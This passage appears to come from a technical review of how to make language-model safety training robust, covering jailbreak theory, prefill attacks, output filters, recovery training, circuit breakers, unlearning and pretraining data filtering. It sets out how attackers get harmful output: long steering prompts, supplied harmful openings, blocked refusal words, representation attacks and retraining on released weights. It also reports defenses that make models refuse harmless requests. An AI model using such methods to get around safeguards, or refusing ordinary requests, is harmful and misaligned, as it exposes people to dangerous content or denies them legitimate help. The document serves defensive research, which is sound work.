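Other evidence on training directly against a failure is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But the failures were already known, and a model trained this way could still enter the behavior often in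 some unusual context. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

A developer can check this by keeping one kind of context, such as tool use, out of the training data and measuring entry there. If entry has fallen in the held-out context too, it has probably fallen in some other contexts nobody tested. If it hasn't, the developer needs broader training data before considering a deeper edit. That data doesn't have to resemble the test closely. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the tests improved noticeably faster.

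### Text that users write

A user who wants the behavior can search for a context that makes entry likely, or write one. Wolf and colleagues use a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds to analyze how much text this takes.

They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behavior in question. A model's score is the average over the sentences it would produce. They then write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

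P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. Once there is a prompt s, the odds between the components become

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

By Bayes' rule, a prompt that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the other components shifts the odds towards the bad component, and the model's next sentence then mostly comes from it.

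The framework needs two conditions. The first is distinguishability. For text drawn from P₋, the KL divergence between the two components' next-sentence distributions must average more than some β > 0, however long the text already is. Each such sentence then adds more than β to the log-odds on average. The second condition is that the bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after every prompt.

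Under these conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

The number of sentences a user needs to bring out the bad component depends on the logarithm of α. Suppose each sentence adds one nat, the unit of natural logarithms, so that the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 per sentence. If α is 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after log 99, or about 4.6, sentences. If training has cut α to 0.000001, they become even after about 13.8. Making the bad component 10,000 times rarer therefore means the user needs about nine more sentences.

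Training could make the user's task easier. Suppose it cut α to 0.000001 but also raised the evidence per sentence from one nat to five, because good and bad text had become easier to tell apart. The odds would then be even after 2.8 sentences instead of 4.6. Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama-2-13B, where they estimated β to be about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one, but they leave it as a conjecture.

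They extend the theorem to some common protections:

- An operator can put a well-behaved text before the user's prompt. The length that guarantees misbehavior then grows roughly in proportion to that text.
- In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write enough to outweigh them.
- An operator can generate n replies and send the best-behaved one. This adds log(n)/β sentences, so choosing from 100 replies adds about 4.6 sentences at one nat each.

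### How far the theorem applies

Any distribution can be split in two, so the mixture alone assumes almost nothing. The important assumption is that one part misbehaves after every possible prompt. A model might have learned to refuse a certain request whatever came before it, in which case no such part has to exist. Wolf and colleagues support their view with the finding that the internal representations of LLaMA-family models cluster roughly by good and bad behavior.

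They also tested the prediction on Llama-2-13B-Chat, using personality traits and political opinions as the behaviors. Nobody can extract the true bad component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly as a stand-in. The chat model began to behave badly after reading about three sentences written by this copy. An introductory text that encouraged good behavior delayed this by about one sentence. Across their experiments, β ranged from 5 to 20 nats per sentence and log(1/α) from 18 to 30 nats, so even the slowest combination, 30 nats at 5 nats per sentence, takes only six sentences.

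Opinions may be an easy case, because almost every sentence can reveal one. A request for technical instructions might provide much less evidence per sentence, and the evidence may run out. Wolf and colleagues allow β to shrink as a power of the prompt's length, which can greatly change how many sentences are needed. If the first sentence adds one nat, the second a half, the third a third and so on, a behavior with a weight of 0.01 reaches even odds after 56 sentences. One with a weight of 0.000001 needs about 560,000, more than most operators would accept in a prompt. If each sentence adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds two nats, and neither behavior reaches even odds.

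Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists, and their second result also addresses how to find one. If the evidence doesn't vary too much from sentence to sentence, most sufficiently long texts drawn from the bad component will work. The experiment with the fine-tuned copy suggests that an imitation of that component can be good enough.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the next sentence. A model can adopt the tone of the behavior without being able to produce working instructions. Su, Kempe and Ullrich object to treating language models as generators of single sentences, and in *Mission Impossible* (2024) they model longer pieces of text instead. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a certain object, and a query, the way of asking about it. The user can change only the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are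 possible, and that harmful answers remain possible after safety training. From these and some further assumptions, they prove that safety training cannot rule out successful attacks.

Su and colleagues support the second assumption with earlier experiments in which changing only how a model's tokens were sampled produced varied harmful answers to direct requests. Their theorem nonetheless assumes that the continuation mechanism still works. Wolf and colleagues make a similar assumption when they require the bad component to stay bad. Neither theorem applies to a model that can no longer produce the content, because its bad component would produce nothing harmful, however likely that component became.

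If users can write long prompts and have a reason to elicit the behavior, lowering the entry probability further will not help much. An operator can limit prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues mention as a possible guardrail, but many legitimate uses need long prompts. Otherwise, the developer has to change staying or content, or the operator has to check the model's output.

### Openings that users supply

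A prefill, which is an opening supplied for the model's response, bypasses any reduction in entry probability. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can decide whether to accept prefills.

In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation still recommended prefill, in which a request ends with a partial reply for Claude to continue, as a way to control the format of replies or keep Claude in character, except when the model used extended thinking. Anthropic's current documentation warns that such requests return an error on models that do not support prefill. These include Claude 4.6 and later, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software that connects programs to AI models. The restriction also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

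This protects a model without changing any of its parameters, and users lose little except a convenient way to control format. But it covers only the start of the current reply. Anthropic's interface still lets a customer include earlier turns for the assistant, so someone could invent a conversation in which the model has already complied. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, such a conversation is evidence for the bad component, so it raises the entry probability without setting it to 1. Another Anthropic change in 2026 may disrupt programs that rewrite earlier turns, though Anthropic says it is meant to prevent distillation, in which developers train other models on Claude's outputs.

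Openings can also come from sources other than users. If a connection fails halfway through a reply and a program asks the model to continue, the partial reply is an opening. An agent may also take over a task that another agent started badly. An operator who relies on refusing openings has to look for these cases as well.

### Filters outside the model

An operator can also run a separate filter that reads the model's replies and blocks harmful ones. Unlike a lower entry probability, the filter works however the behavior started. If it stops 99% of completed harmful replies, it would lower the 0.72 in the worked example to 0.0072, close to the 0.0048 of the model with the raised exit probability.

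Anthropic reports that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters of this type. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filters on a wide range of forbidden questions. This is good evidence that the prototype has no easy, general weakness, but some individual replies may still have got through.

Filters work especially well when the operator acts on what they catch. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful replies and the operator closes an account after ten catches. Someone who keeps trying has about a 10% chance of getting a harmful reply past the filter before losing the account. Without the limit, they would eventually succeed. This calculation optimistically assumes that the filter's misses are independent, but a user who finds one disguise that works can use it again.

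How much a filter can detect depends on the behavior. Instructions for making a poison have to appear in the reply to be useful, but an agent can delete a file without writing down its reason. Lindsey warns that as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers may catch fewer problems by reading what models write. An operator has less reason to rely on a filter for behaviors that depend on this unwritten reasoning.

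### Access to the weights

Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can supply any opening, switch off the filters, delete the parameters that refusal needs, or retrain the model. A lower entry probability gives almost no protection against someone who does this to get the behavior. The developer has to change the content factor in a way that survives retraining. This is much harder than making the model score poorly on a forced-entry test.

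But most people who retrain a model probably have other goals, such as making it better at customer service. Whether a lower entry probability survives that kind of training is a separate question. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this question in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools.

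Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. One is to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin, but the request doesn't specify the new dose. The original Qwen-2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training, the model asked what the new dose should be.

Plaut trained each model for safety with DPO and then for helpfulness, and compared it with a model trained only for helpfulness and another trained only for safety. The share of the safety gain that persisted is

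(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If the three scores were 2.26, 1.0 and 2.5, for example, the share would be 1.26/1.5, or 84%. The average share across the four models was also 84% at both penalty strengths Plaut tried, with individual results ranging from 64% to slightly over 100%. In the reverse order, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness, leaving averages of 11% and 4%.

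This is evidence that a safety change can survive later training when nobody is trying to undo it, but the evidence is limited. Plaut used one benchmark and one training method, and notes that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. The models also scored poorly on safety to begin with, so the experiment tests safety training that Plaut added rather than the developers' original training. It covers only caution in using tools, and Plaut cites earlier studies of chat models in which even harmless training data weakened refusals. Anyone who adapts a model should therefore measure its entry probability again afterwards.

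Across all the training runs in the experiment, models that became safer also became less helpful, with a fairly strong linear relation (R² = 0.77). This happened even when Plaut trained for both goals at once and the training data included examples of agents that were both safe and helpful.

### What an entry cut saves

The main advantage of lowering only the entry probability is that the model can keep its knowledge. Toxicologists and poisoners need some of the same chemistry, so removing it would affect both, whereas the entry probability can vary with the request. The model can still explain how a poison affects the body while refusing to explain how to make it. If the refusals are too broad, the developer can adjust them without retraining the model on chemistry.

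Deeper edits are more likely to have side effects. For example, Orgad and colleagues' pruned Llama model refused ordinary finance questions. All users are exposed to such side effects, including the great majority who would never have tried to start the behavior.

Lowering the entry probability is also easy, since refusal training mostly has to make the first few words of a refusal likely. A developer could reasonably stop there for a chatbot that should not swear at customers, if the service doesn't let anyone supply the opening of the chatbot's reply and the entry probability is low in every context that will arise.

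If the behavior is giving dangerous instructions, lowering the entry probability is not enough for a hosted model, because some users will look for text that starts the behavior. Adding a filter and a limit on repeated attempts may be enough, and both leave the model's knowledge intact. Neither protection applies to released weights, so a developer planning a release has to change the later factors first, accept that some people will get the behavior back, or keep the weights private.

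## Changing what the model does after entry

If users can supply an opening or write long prompts, the developer has to change what the model does after entry. The developer can either raise the exit probability, so that the model stops the behavior, or damage the continuation mechanism, so that the model continues but produces nothing that works.

A forced-entry test alone may not distinguish a model with a raised exit probability from one with damaged content. In the worked example, once an evaluator supplies the opening, the first model completes the behavior 0.48% of the time and the second 0.09%, so both look safe. If someone also prevents the models from leaving the behavior, for instance by blocking the words that usually begin a refusal, the staying factor becomes 1 in both. The first model then completes the behavior 80% of the time, and the second 0.1%.

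### Training the model to turn back

Ordinary refusal training rarely includes answers that begin harmfully, so Qi and colleagues added some to the data. They collected 256 triplets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came directly after the request in half of the training examples and after the first k tokens of the harmful answer in the other half, with k drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. Examples of the second kind can switch to a refusal in the middle of a harmful instruction, which people would hardly ever write and models would hardly ever sample.

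They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

0.2 × average of −log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer) + 0.8 × average of −log P(original reply | ordinary request)

The first term counts only the refusal tokens, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening. The second uses the model's own earlier replies to ordinary instructions, which discourages other changes.

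Supervised training pushes much harder on the exit probability than reinforcement learning does, because its data contains the refusal whether or not the model would have written it. For a model that turns back after 2% of bad openings, each bad opening pushes the log-odds of turning back with a strength of 0.98 in supervised training but only 0.0196 in reinforcement learning.

The table shows the share of harmful replies on the HEx-PHI requests before and after this training.

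| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request followed by text optimized to prevent refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The gains were largest on supplied openings, which the training data contained. The model lost little general ability. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming rose or fell by at most 1.3 points.

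Later tests were less favorable. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tried much longer openings, taken from harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. With 500 tokens supplied, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. Without that training, it refused in at most 1.3%. So the habit of turning back partly carried over to openings far longer than the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues had used, but it weakened with length. (Zhang and colleagues looked for a refusal only in the next 50 tokens, so the model may sometimes have turned back later.)

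The new exits were also fragile. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the Gemma model's refusal rate after 100 supplied tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their model withstood harmless fine-tuning slightly better than the original did, but was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Both findings could be true if harmless fine-tuning affects exits more than entry.

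An operator who offers fine-tuning as a service can protect entry separately. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmful examples while penalizing changes to the first five tokens of its replies. Harmful replies rose to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. This works only if the operator controls the training.

Zhang and colleagues report that recovery training often made models refuse harmless requests at double-digit rates. In their Gemma model, however, the refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest fell from 14.0% before the training to 12.8% after it.

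### A penalty for failing to recover

Young derives an objective that rewards turning back at every position. It needs a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that signal a turn towards refusal, and a supply of harmful openings. The developer minimizes

λ × expected harm + μ × Σ_t γ^(t−1) × P(no recovery token at position t | harmful opening) + KL divergence from the reference model

where μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, makes it weaker at later positions. Past the harm horizon, where nothing the model writes changes the harm score, the first term has no effect. The other two then have an exact optimum for each opening:

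log-odds of recovery after training = log-odds before + μγ^(t−1)

The penalty shifts the log-odds of recovery by a constant at a given position. A shift of 5 raises a 1% chance of recovery to about 60%. If the shift decays by 1% per token, it is only 0.68 at position 200, which raises a 1% chance to about 2%.

Increasing the penalty is an inefficient way to offset the decay. With these numbers, recovery falls below 10% after about 74 tokens. Doubling μ delays this by only 69 tokens, because the protected length grows with the logarithm of μ. Setting γ to 1 removes the decay, but the model then has to deviate from the reference model at every position, however late.

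A shift of 5 from a 1% chance adds 2.1 to the KL divergence at that position, nearly ten times the 0.22 that the entry cut adds in the worked example. In practice the shift may add much less to the KL penalty, because the penalty averages over text the model itself writes, and a trained model hardly ever writes harmful openings. Young shows that if an opening is 100 times more common in the training supply than in the model's own output, the optimal shift there is 100 times larger.

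The required shift also depends on the starting probability. If recovery starts at one in a million, reaching 50% takes a shift of 13.8. The theorem also assumes that training can set the distribution after every opening independently, which may be impossible in a network with shared parameters. And a model can produce a recovery token without leaving the behavior, since a sentence that starts with "I" might continue the recipe.

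### How exits accumulate

The model can exit the behavior at every token, so even a low exit probability per token can end the behavior in most long replies. The table shows how many runs are still in the behavior if that probability is constant.

| Exit probability per token | After 10 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
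| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost none |

By this arithmetic, a model with a 1% chance of leaving at every token would abandon nearly all long answers, even without recovery training. Models complete many long answers, which suggests that their usual exit probability is well below 1%.

The arithmetic assumes that each token is an independent trial with the same exit probability. If half of all runs have an exit probability of 2% per token and the other half have none, the average at the first token is still 1%, but 50% of runs remain after 500 tokens, rather than 0.7%, because only the first half can end. An evaluator who measures the average exit probability over the first 20 tokens and extrapolates would expect about 1% to remain, which is too low by a factor of nearly 50. Supplying openings of several lengths and measuring the exit probability after each is safer.

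The calculation also assumes that the model never returns to the behavior after leaving it. Some of the fine-tuned coding models that Tian and colleagues studied began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway, so a test should let the reply continue after the refusal. The result ultimately depends on how much useful content the model produces before it exits. If the dangerous part of an answer takes 100 tokens, an exit probability of 1% per token lets 37% of runs finish it.

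### Making the model decide again

A developer can add exits without further training. In chat models, a fixed marker opens each of the assistant's turns, and refusal training places refusals directly after it. Zhang and colleagues found that when they inserted this marker in the middle of a harmful reply, the model often refused. The marker makes the model generate an opening again, which repeats the entry decision with the harmful text now in its context.

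The first version checks the reply at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It copies the reply so far, adds the marker and generates up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply. With 500 harmful tokens supplied, this method raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from almost zero to between 79% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 supplied tokens without the method, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500.

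The second version skips the extra text. A linear classifier uses the network's internal values at the inserted marker to classify the reply as harmful or harmless. It stopped at least 99.7% of the same replies in the Gemma model, and its rate was also close to 100% in a DeepSeek reasoning model, where the first version did worse. The DeepSeek model's internal values differed between harmful and harmless replies even when the model did not go on to refuse.

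At the start of a reply, the model's internal values looked much alike for harmful and harmless conversations. As the reply grew, the values at an inserted marker separated the two increasingly well, while the values at the last ordinary token became more mixed. Further training did not easily remove the signal. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the classifier still caught more than 99% of harmful replies with 100 supplied tokens, and after harmful fine-tuning it caught about 90% in the Gemma model.

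A check every 100 tokens that catches 90% of harmful replies is equivalent to an exit probability of about 2.3% per token, if successive checks fail independently. They may not, since a reply that looks harmless at one check probably looks harmless at the next. The model can also output up to 100 tokens before the first check. But the classifier takes only about 25 milliseconds per check, and in the Gemma model it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the XSTest requests and at most 1.8% of the questions in any of seven standard benchmarks.

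This method raises the exit probability of the whole system without changing the model's parameters. Like an external filter, it therefore protects only a model that the operator runs.

### Writing the decision down first

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, describes a different way to use the model's judgment. Before each reply, the model writes one line assessing what the user wants and one line stating whether it will comply or refuse. In one version of the training, the reward follows a simple rule. The researchers know whether each practice conversation is harmful, so the model earns 1 if its written decision is correct and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could earn the reward by announcing a decision and never answering.

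Training the models to write two lines, an assessment and a decision, raised the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. Instructing the models to write the two lines, without training, raised it only to 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively. The decision line mattered most. A version trained to write only the assessment was less safe than the original model against attacks by human testers.

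This mostly changes entry, which now happens at the decision line. When the researchers wrote "refuse" into that line, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they wrote "comply", the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained ones remained far safer, so the training also had some effect after the decision. To test how far into the reply that effect lasted, the researchers wrote in a refusal decision followed by the start of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model resisted short openings well and longer ones less well. The trained Qwen model was hardly better than the untrained one after a long opening.

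The change also made both models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, the refusal rate for these requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in the Llama model and from 7.2% to 26.4% in the Qwen model. On XSB, which also tests for refusals of harmless requests, both models refused more than half of them after the change.

None of these methods is designed to remove the content. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) found that harmful continuations can remain among a model's highest-ranked next words after recovery training. The training can therefore make a refusal the most probable next step without disabling the mechanism that continues harmful text, and anyone who controls how the model's words are chosen may still be able to get the content.

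### Circuit breakers

A developer who wants to damage the continuation mechanism can train on the network's internal values instead of its words. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compare the internal values, or representations, of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original. They minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

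- On harmful answers, the loss is the cosine similarity between the new and the original representations, with negative values counted as zero. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, so training turns the representation away from the one that used to produce the harmful answer.
- On ordinary conversations, the loss is the distance between the new and the original representations, which training keeps small.

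Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with it split evenly between the two losses. For models that already refuse, Zou and colleagues remove the harmful requests and keep only the answers, so the training acts on the text of the answer, whatever led to it. They also add examples of refusals to the ordinary conversations, because without them the model became more robust but lost general ability.

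| | Mistral-7B, before | After | Llama-3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to plain requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmful replies with an opening supplied | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Conversation score out of 10 (MT-Bench) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Refusals in ordinary chats (WildChat) | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

In the Mistral model, supplying an opening no longer changed the rate of harmful replies, as one would expect from an edit that acts after entry.

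It is less clear whether the edit damages the mechanism or only interrupts it. In one example, the Llama model's representations changed sharply while it was still processing the supplied opening, before it had generated a word. This looks like a detector inside the network that scrambles whatever follows harmful text. Zou and colleagues also trained a small, separate classifier to monitor the original model's internal values and halt generation when it detected harm. Across five kinds of test, the Mistral model gave harmful replies an average of 14.3% of the time with the classifier and 11.2% with circuit breakers. For the Llama model, the averages were 6.8% and 3.1%. Detecting harm and stopping therefore provided most of the benefit, although none of the attacks had been designed to evade the classifier.

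If circuit breakers work only when the network recognizes text as harmful, they should fail on harmful text that it does not recognize. Some evidence supports this. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to the trained one, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalized less than training on a broad one.

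Later tests found further limits. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that a modified attack on the model's input representations succeeded every time, so the original results probably overestimate how robust circuit breakers are. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that retraining brought back suppressed abilities under every unlearning method it tested. Both the attack and retraining require access to the model's internals.

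These defenses mainly harm ordinary users by making the model refuse safe requests that resemble harmful ones. *X-Boundary* (2025) found that models trained without an explicit boundary treated the representations of such requests as harmful. It adds a training term that separates them from the representations of harmful requests, and reports the lowest rate of unnecessary refusals among the defenses it compared. The method did less well when *ShallowDefend* applied it with its own training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became much safer, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 16.8% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 50.3% on XSB.

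Their attempt to use it on Qwen3-8B also exposed a problem. The loss on ordinary text is a distance, so it depends on the size of the model's internal values, while the loss on harmful text is a cosine and does not. These values were typically about 10 in the Llama model and 182 in the Qwen model. With the original settings, the ordinary-text loss overwhelmed the harmful-text loss, and the harmful representations did not change. Developers who apply such a method to a new model have to check that it changed anything.

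### Editing where facts are looked up

Some behaviors consist of stating particular facts, and a developer can try to edit the part of the model that retrieves them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages in how a model answers a question about an athlete's sport. In the lookup stage, certain layers add the sport to the internal values that represent the athlete. In the extraction stage, other parts of the network turn this information into an answer in the required form.

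Many methods for locating a fact measure which components most affect the output, and they tend to select the extraction stage. An edit there can stop the model from giving the answer in one format while leaving the fact available in others. Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training classifiers to name the sport from each layer's values and noting where accuracy rose sharply. They then changed only those layers, using a loss with one term that makes a false answer more probable for the facts to be edited, one that preserves other facts, and one that preserves the prediction of general text.

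They compared the lookup edits with edits elsewhere in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, changing which sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. All the edits were trained on the original question format. On multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful degree, and they led the alternatives by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. After edits to the components that most affect the output, classifiers could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

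Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after lookup edits and up to 63% after edits chosen by their effect on the output. The evidence for this difference comes from one task. When they edited every athlete in a sport, all the edits were easy to reverse, because a model retrained on half of the basketball players can guess that the rest play basketball too. On a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered nothing after any edit.

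The side effects were small. On the varied facts, the lookup edits changed answers about similar but unrelated subjects slightly less often than the other edits did. But recalling an athlete's sport takes a single retrieval, while giving instructions for making something requires combining many facts with planning and general skill. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis of each model. The results support editing as a way to remove a short list of facts, but provide little evidence on whether it could remove a complex ability.

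### Choosing between exit and damage

The length of the behavior often determines which method to use. Turning back works well against a 500-token recipe, because the model has hundreds of chances to leave before the answer is useful. It does little against a ten-token behavior, such as revealing a password or sending a command to delete a file, where an exit probability of 1% per token would stop only about a tenth of attempts. For short behaviors, the developer has to damage the content or have a check run before the output takes effect.

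The choice also depends on who has access to the model. If the operator runs the model and controls how it selects words, exits are probably better because they are easy to add and leave the model's knowledge in place. If the weights will be public, anyone can suppress the exits, so the content has to change. Retraining may reverse that change too, so a developer who is still planning the model should consider leaving the relevant material out of its training data.

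The two kinds of edit also fail differently. If a model stops partway through a harmless request, the user sees a refusal and can rephrase or look elsewhere. If an edit meant to damage certain content also damages other content, the user may get a confident wrong answer and not notice. A toxicologist would much rather have a model that sometimes refuses than one that sometimes gives the wrong dose. Young points out that stopping midway can also be worse than finishing with proper context, so a developer should check where the model stops as well as how often.

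A developer can use both edits. In the worked example, a staying factor of 0.006 and a content factor of 0.001 would multiply to 0.000006 if the two edits fail independently. Recovery training and circuit breakers may not fail independently, because both may depend on the network detecting that the text is harmful, and a disguise that gets past one could get past the other. Raising the exit probability is therefore better combined with an edit that doesn't depend on detection, such as deleting the parameters that harmful answers need, than with another that does.

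## Keeping the continuation mechanism from being learned

Removing a behavior from a finished model means blocking or damaging a continuation mechanism that already works. If the mechanism never forms, raising the entry probability does little to produce the behavior. In the worked example, supplying an opening brought the completion rate back to 0.72. A model that never learned the content might complete the behavior one time in a thousand, however it starts.

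Thirty examples were enough to restore most of the harmful answers in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models. Retraining also takes more work if the model lacks the knowledge, because the training data then have to supply it. Anyone who wants the behavior back needs that material as well as computing power.

To get this advantage, a developer has to act during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or repeat much of that stage.

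### Leaving the material out

The simplest option is to filter the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, a small model trained to distinguish the unwanted material from ordinary biology. About 92% of documents had fewer than two of the terms and skipped the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

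They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training data. For a weaker filter, they used the classifier in a short final phase of training, where it restored about half of the documents the word list had caught.

The filtered models scored at chance on questions about the removed knowledge when they had to rate each answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but that format gives hints. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original version of the benchmark. The filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

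O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted learning it for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers, one of those safeguards, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

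Ten thousand steps is still not much, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, because the document collection they used for the attack and its accompanying tests cost their makers more than $200,000. They did not test an attack with worse data.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the filtered-out information with false information, by adding documents in which a language model had rewritten the facts. This worked no better than filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

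Removing a whole document because of one dangerous sentence also removes the harmless text around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

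Removing a subject from a model's training data need not make the model worse at declining questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The models with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model did, and hardly any more of the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So a developer can combine finer filtering with a low entry probability.

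Filtering is already the usual safeguard for models of biological sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Evo 2's training data, for example, leave out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. The main practical drawback is that mistakes show up only after an expensive training run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such experiments costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

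### Learning the material in parameters that can be deleted

The model learns whatever a filter misses. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a method that tolerates more mistakes. The developer trains on all the data, lets the unwanted material change only certain parameters, and deletes those parameters at the end. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they directed the updates from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", into 80 units in each of eight layers. After they deleted these units and retrained the model on virology text, its loss on the dangerous biology was still 0.182 higher than before, compared with 0.032 on general web text.

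Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this at Anthropic into selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject, and treat each piece of text according to its label:

- On text labeled as unwanted, the model predicts with all its parameters, but only the reserved ones change.
- On text labeled as wanted, they set the reserved parameters to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
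- On text with no confident label, they train all the parameters as usual.

Unlabeled text could undermine this, because it can teach the unwanted subject to the whole network. In practice, much of that learning ends up in the reserved parameters. Once they have started to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject changes them much more than other text does.

To measure the leak, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leak shrank as they increased the model from 8 million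 to 64 million parameters.

They then removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using its imperfect topic labels. Masking removed more of this knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general ability, but made training about 6% less efficient.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled a related method up to 5 billion parameters. They gave the network a separate small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. This method produced the five versions they compared in one training run, while filtering would take five.

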